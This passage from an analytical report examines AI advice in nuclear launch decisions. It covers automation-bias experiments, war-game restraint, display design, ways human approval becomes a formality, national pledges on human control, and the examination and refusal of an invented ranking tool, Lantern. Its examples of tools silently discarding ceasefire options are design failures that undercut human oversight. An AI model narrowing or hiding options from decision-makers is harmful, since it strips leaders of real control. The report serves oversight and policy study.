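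Orlando also accepts that rival powers may automate anyway. He suggests this could strengthen deterrence, because an attacker would fear a response without conscience or hesitation. Yet he concludes that putting AI into launch decisions would not make nuclear powers more secure. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless he thinks the risk of accidents cancels the added deterrence.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

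Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both among about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

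Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either having completed extensive testing and training or still undergoing it. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

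| People who received AI advice | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|
| Least knowledge and experience of AI | 20 per cent |
| Middling knowledge and experience | 25 per cent |
| Most knowledge and experience | 16 per cent |
| No practice rounds correct | Over 25 per cent |
| All five practice rounds correct | 18 per cent |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern in the first three rows to overconfidence among beginners. People who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too readily, and experts know when to check. The differences are modest, and the figure for experts is the least certain of the three because few participants were near the top of the scale.

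A changed answer is not always a sign of bias, because the advice was sometimes right. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, those with more background in AI used the algorithm more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time overall, counting human and AI advice together, but this figure understates how persuasive the advice was. With two possible answers and advice that was right about half the time, roughly half of the recommendations would have agreed with the person's first answer. If nobody switched in those cases, people switched about 46 per cent of the time when the adviser disagreed with them.

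The task resembles the work of a junior air-defence operator, which is why Horowitz and Kahn thought ordinary adults could stand in for military personnel. It is much less like a president's decision, because a president has minutes instead of seconds, can question advisers, faces enormous stakes and cannot practise with feedback. If the pattern did carry over to leaders, one who had used chatbots a little would be more likely to defer to the machine's advice than one who had never used them.

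Senior people may also slow down when they receive machine advice. In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. This setting is closer to a nuclear crisis than aircraft identification is, but a single game cannot show how often leaders would react this way.

### Restraint in American war games

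*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses the records of 26 political-military war games from 1958 to 1972 to examine how senior American officials behaved with no AI to advise them. The records include discussions in which players explained their choices. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) reports how many of the games contained each reason for not using nuclear weapons; some games contained several.

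| Reason | Games |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality: nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not work | 9 |
| Reputation: use would damage the country's standing | 8 |
| Ethics: use would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent: use would break with past practice | 1 |

Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only reason in one. The players were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s, so the nine-country survey's findings may not apply to leaders.

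Ludvik finds about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable and regrets that Pauly says so little about the scenarios. Pauly describes one only as a "Poland crisis". If the Soviet Union was suppressing a revolt there and NATO did not intervene, as in Hungary in 1956, it is hardly surprising that nobody used a nuclear weapon.

Ludvik takes the low count for ethics as a sign that few policymakers shared a nuclear taboo. But players may leave moral reasons unspoken or express them as concern for reputation. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games at RAND in the early 1950s in which the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back. If that difference came from the players and not from the design of their games, which people take part in a decision could matter as much as requiring that a person take part.

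Pauly's players were closer to real leaders than any survey sample. They included McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide, remarked during the Cuban Missile Crisis that it showed how realistic the war games were. Still, the players knew that nobody would die. Their restraint is a baseline and does not show what they would have done if a machine had recommended a strike. A hint comes from DETEX, a game whose designers had made small nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as they could. The American players still could not see how using them would deter further attack.

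### Time, options and authority

Supporters of AI advice first argue that it saves time. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, hopes that faster analysis would give a president more time to think. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) also outlines the argument that leaders choose better when they have longer, but adds that more people have argued the opposite because algorithms make mistakes.

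Supporters also expect AI to improve leaders' thinking. Keay, in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, believes the greatest strategic disasters come less from irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how a war will unfold. AI could help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control and where they could contain it. A president who felt sure a demonstration strike would end a war could ask the AI for ten ways it might fail, and might find that all the advisers had assumed the enemy would recognise it as a demonstration.

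Critics answer that any time saved may soon disappear. Higgins shares this fear and warns that states may rush to automate and speed up their responses. Shanahan thinks there may be no time in a real crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Critics also expect a polished list of options to narrow the leader's thinking, because a president who sees three detailed strike plans may not ask why the list doesn't include a ceasefire.

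The third concern is that people may trust a tool more than they should. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that better systems may be safer in some cases but lead to overconfidence in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch nine errors in ten, so they accept wrong advice 1 per cent of the time. An improved version is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but its users relax and catch only four errors in ten. They now accept wrong advice 1.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than before the tool improved.

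Machine support can speed up confirmation, but this gives a leader more time to decide only if the procedure reserves the minutes saved. Staff could use them to present more options, and the Carnegie game suggests that leaders might spend them trying to understand the advice. The case for machine support is stronger in a crisis that lasts for weeks, when there is time to challenge an assumption and look for evidence.

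### How to present the advice

Horowitz and Kahn used only one format, a single recommendation given after the person had answered, so their results cannot show which format is best. The case for each choice below rests mostly on reasoning and past alarms.

If officers record their own view before seeing the machine's, reviewers can tell how often the machine changed their minds and whether those changes were correct. Nobody in the nine-country experiment saw the advice first, so it is unknown whether recording a view first makes people more independent. It might also make them stubborn. In a ten-minute decision, officers may only have time for a short note such as "probably false, only five missiles".

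A single recommendation invites a yes or no, while a long list leaves too little time to consider each option. Three or four different kinds of option, such as waiting, raising the alert level, negotiating and striking, would be more useful than three sizes of strike. Staff can still steer the choice by placing their favourite between two extremes, so the leader needs to be able to ask for other options.

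In the earlier two-sensor example, a shared fault could cut the chance that a double alarm is real from 99 to 16 per cent. In such a case, the leader should see both figures and the reason for the gap, because an average would hide the question staff most need to answer, which is whether the sensors share a fault. The false alarm of 1960, which had a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent, is the best historical argument against relying on one precise number. A general label such as "extensively tested" may do little to help. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, describing the algorithm that way raised the rate of changed answers by only about 1.7 percentage points. The algorithm's advice was no more accurate when it carried that description.

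A table of weights is hard to absorb in a crisis, but the tool can show what would reverse its advice. In the earlier launch example, with a 99 per cent chance that the attack was real and a gain of 5 million lives from launching, the display could show that launching ranks first only if a mistaken launch would kill fewer than 495 million people. A leader who expected a mistaken launch to cause a worldwide famine would then know to reject the recommendation. This gives leaders a practical way to use their power to change the goal, though nobody has shown that they would read such a line correctly under pressure.

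Higgins recommends that decision-makers always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources, and suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support the first recommendation, because officers exposed both errors by checking the sensors directly. Asking one language model to argue against itself is a weaker check, because both answers may rest on the same faulty report. Leaders may also learn to ignore a counterargument that appears every time, so it should cite a fact that someone can verify.

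**An option to wait.** The display should include a forecast of what staff would learn by waiting, and when. In Barrett and colleagues' model, for example, another five minutes would resolve 76 per cent of false alarms. The display should also show what the country might lose in those five minutes. Petrov's case supports waiting in one respect, because he could not confirm at the console that the alarm was false, and this became clear only as time passed.

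Shanahan would also require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, whatever the format. Without this disclosure, a leader might treat a model's summary and a human report based on it as two independent opinions.

### When human approval becomes a formality

A procedure can require a person's approval and still leave that person no real choice. Reviewers can look for four signs.

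| Sign | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| No time to check the advice | Run the whole procedure in an exercise and time what is left between the advice and the deadline |
| No independent source | Trace each item on the screen to its origin, then switch off the AI and see whether staff can still assess the attack |
| A penalty for overruling the machine | Find out what happened to people who overruled it, including those who were wrong |
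| Options removed before the leader sees them | Compare the first list of options with the last and ask who removed each one |

Penalties are easy to overlook because they may not appear in any rule about AI. According to Messmer, Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol, even though he was right. The Associated Press thought they most likely gave him no reward because that would have exposed the satellites' failure. An officer who knew that history might pass on an alarm he believed to be false, because nobody would blame him for following procedure.

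Habit, like a penalty, can discourage operators from overriding a machine. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two Patriot accidents that killed three people in 2003 partly to an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings, even though the operators were formally able to intervene.

Records of past decisions can show that human approval was a formality, if reviewers know how often the machine was wrong. Suppose a tool with an error rate of 5 per cent made 200 recommendations and nobody overruled it. People then approved about ten mistakes. Exercises allow a more direct test, in which testers mix 50 wrong recommendations with 50 sound ones and count how many of each the officers reject. Officers who accept 45 of the wrong ones add very little, and so do officers who reject 45 of each kind.

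The removal of options is the hardest sign for a leader to notice. Suppose a system drafts twelve responses and a filter cuts them to three strikes of different sizes, discarding a ceasefire offer because it scored badly on restoring deterrence. The president may question the advisers at length and choose the smallest strike. But the filter has already removed every alternative to a strike, and the president will not know this unless the display also lists the nine discarded options and why each was removed.

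## Deciding whether a system may be used

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over nuclear weapons or over decisions to use them. But they have no agreed rules on how AI may be used in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet that collects their statements. These statements therefore give little guidance to an official who has to approve or reject a tool that ranks options.

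### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026, in a report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" but left out the words "all actions critical to", perhaps only for length. The 2022 wording seems to require a person at every critical step, whereas a government could claim to meet the 2026 wording with less human involvement.

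Congress set out a narrower principle in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This protects the step after the president has decided. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to bar the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but the ban did not cover advice.

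The joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which that decision is based. The table compares the statement with the other states' positions and their votes on a United Nations resolution in December 2025. India's latest statement comes from News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

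| State | Position | UN vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Against |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) | Against |
| France | Human control over all critical actions, in a 2022 paper with Britain and the United States | Against |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" (2026) | Against |
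| China | Human control over the decision (2024) and ultimate human responsibility (2025) | Abstained |
| India | Humans should take the decision (October 2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" and urges other nuclear states to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel and North Korea | No clear official position by October 2025 | Against |

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and that rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN record lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic among the nine votes against, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore research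 school, notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Britain, France and the United States could vote against the General Assembly resolution without breaking their promises, because it asked for control over whole command systems and for published policies, which they had not promised. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American delegates objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime". General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

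The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that began in September 2026. In December 2026, 75 states called for full human control at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states did not attend, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

### What the promises leave open

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop applies to weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target, so it is hard to apply to a tool that only gives advice. A ranked list clearly informs a president, so the American promise of 2022 to keep a human in the loop could cover one. But that human might be the official who sets the weights, the officer who checks the list or the president who reads it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su,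 Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states had not fully explained which actions they regard as critical.

In the earlier example, a filter left the president only strikes to choose from. If officers carried out the resulting order by hand, it would satisfy both section 1638 and the wording of the US–China statement. Neither covers who sets a tool's objective, which options the tool may drop or how it is tested.

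States have found it hard to agree on more precise wording. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the terms have no clear legal definition. The United States dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions from its 2023 declaration on military AI after officials from non-nuclear states questioned it. Su and colleagues report that some of these officials feared the principle would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

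### Who would examine a system

The most detailed proposal for testing is the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Testers would measure how often a model invents information under a wide range of realistic conditions. They would also watch how operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on the software. Five government bodies, including Strategic Command and the agency responsible for warheads, would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it.

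These tests would find many faults, but the memo does not address what the tool should achieve. A tool could make nothing up, resist every attack and keep its operators alert, yet rank options by whether they keep the government in power. Strategic Command would also help judge tools it intends to use.

Fail-safe reviews, which are periodic checks that nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use, would be more independent. The United States conducted one in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country that take account of AI. Past reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but both assumptions may be false for AI. The new reviews would need to cover intelligence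 analysis and targeting as well as the command system. They would also need teams that include both AI developers and nuclear operators, because people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many operators do not understand the models.

Periodic reviews can fall behind the software. As a hypothetical example, if reviewers examined a system every five years and the supplier replaced its model every six months, nine out of ten versions would never be reviewed.

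Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states tell one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising, then consider how those risks might arise in each function of nuclear command. Within each state, regulators would follow the model of the European Union's AI Act and set stricter standards for riskier uses, including those in classified programmes. They also suggest a shutdown mechanism. This would be more useful for a weapon than for an advisory system, because shutting down an advisory system does not undo the influence of a recommendation the president has already read.

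Arms Control Today published two features on the problem in November 2026. *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations* concerns nuclear operations in general. *AI and Nuclear Command* argues that security agreements between states must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The examiners under such agreements would presumably have to include foreign governments or an international body they trust.

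Secrecy would limit all of these reviews. Realistic tests may require highly sensitive military data, so outside researchers could not repeat them. Independent reviewers would need security clearances, which the government under review would grant or refuse. The problem is worse between rival states, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) includes the difficulty of international verification among its principles. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector who sees one copy of a program cannot tell whether the command centre runs the same one. A government could still publish the questions its examiners asked, whether the tool passed and who approved it, while keeping the weights and test data secret.

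### An approval record and a refusal

An examiner needs a written record short enough for a senior official to read in full. The table lists seven entries and applies them to Lantern, an invented tool. In the test case, an enemy has invaded an ally and fired one nuclear weapon over the sea as a warning. Lantern compares negotiation with a limited nuclear strike on an enemy base.

| Entry | What the record should contain | What Lantern's supplier submitted |
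|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision, the users and the situations the tool does not cover | Ranks responses to limited nuclear use for the president; no exclusions |
| Outcomes | What the tool counts, for whom and over what period, and what it omits | Counts own deaths within 30 days and the loss of the ally; omits foreign deaths and famine |
| Weights | Each weight or range and the official who approved it | Losing the ally is as bad as 2 million own deaths; the supplier's engineers chose this |
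| Probabilities | The source of each estimate | 80 per cent that the enemy stops after the strike, from a language model; 60 per cent that negotiation loses the ally, from three war games |
| Changed assumptions | The ranking under other weights, probabilities and outcomes | Nothing |
| Tests | The exact version tested, its advice over repeated runs and how often users caught its mistakes | 30 runs of one case, 12 of which left out a ceasefire; no tests with users |
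| Withdrawal | The events that suspend approval and the person who can order it | No conditions; the supplier may update the model at any time |

Lantern predicts 5 million deaths in the president's country within 30 days if the enemy does not stop. The expected loss from striking is therefore 0.2 × 5 million = 1 million. Lantern predicts no further deaths from negotiation, so the expected loss from negotiating is 0.6 × 2 million = 1.2 million, and the strike ranks first. The supplier did not test other assumptions, so the examiner does. The losses below are in millions of deaths or their equivalent.

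| Assumption | Strike | Negotiate | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 1.0 | 1.2 | Strike |
| The enemy has a 70 per cent chance of stopping | 1.5 | 1.2 | Negotiate |
| Losing the ally is as bad as 1.5 million deaths | 1.0 | 0.9 | Negotiate |
| Losing the ally is as bad as 3 million deaths | 1.0 | 1.8 | Strike |
| The tool counts two years of own deaths, 30 million if the enemy does not stop | 6.0 | 1.2 | Negotiate |

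The examiner refuses to approve Lantern for advice on nuclear use. The changes in ranking would not alone justify refusal, because some choices are close and a tool can show both results. But Lantern recommends a nuclear strike based on a weight that no official approved and a death count that stops before any famine. It also sometimes leaves out the ceasefire, and its supplier could replace the tested model the day after approval.

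The government could correct most of these faults. The president could approve a range for the weight, analysts could extend the death count to two years, staff could fix a minimum list of options, and the contract could forbid unapproved updates. The 80 per cent figure would remain a problem, because there are no records of how a nuclear-armed enemy responds to a limited nuclear strike. With the longer death count, the strike ranks first only if the chance that the enemy stops is above 96 per cent, and nobody could support such a precise claim. The examiner might still allow planners to use a corrected Lantern in peacetime exercises, where that threshold would help them see how much a limited strike depends on the enemy's restraint.

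Good test results would not have been enough for approval either. Shanahan points out that no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle. Under that principle, the supplier has to show that the tool is fit to use, and a blank entry in the record leads to refusal.

### Should governments refuse AI advice altogether?

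If every tool that ranks nuclear options needs numbers like Lantern's 80 per cent, a government could reasonably refuse them all. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, would prohibit AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets once a nuclear war has begun. He considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and thinks language models are too unpredictable for nuclear operations. He would allow AI in early warning, so his proposal is narrower than a ban on all AI advice, but he would keep warning software physically disconnected from launch authority.

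A complete ban has practical attractions. Officials can more easily check whether a ranking tool is present than whether its weights are sensible. Approving a tool might also make leaders trust it more than the evidence justifies. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack loses little by taking longer to decide. It can also adopt the ban alone, without having to verify what its rivals do.

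The main argument against a ban is that officers would use AI anyway and nobody would examine how. Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission, where it helps to analyse large amounts of data. A president could refuse every ranking tool and still receive a briefing that relies on AI analysis. During a crisis, an officer might ask a general-purpose model for options and present them as staff work. There would be no record of the model, the prompt or the options the model left out, and a ban would give the officer a reason to hide this information.

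An approved tool can do more harm than a less reliable banned one because staff use it more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approved tool gives seriously bad advice 3 per cent of the time and staff use it in 90 per cent of crises. Bad advice would then reach the leader in 2.7 per cent of crises. If staff instead used an unexamined model in 20 per cent of crises despite a ban, and it gave seriously bad advice 10 per cent of the time, bad advice would reach the leader in 2 per cent. With these numbers, the ban does better unless staff use unexamined models in more than 27 per cent of crises.

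The reply justifies enforcing a ban carefully, but not approving a tool that fails examination. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and for independent audits. A government could combine these measures with a ban on AI that ranks nuclear options or selects targets, and require an approval record for the warning and intelligence tools it still allows. Auditors could trace the options in an exercise briefing back to the people who wrote them. Staff would be more likely to admit using a model if the rules protected those who reported it promptly.
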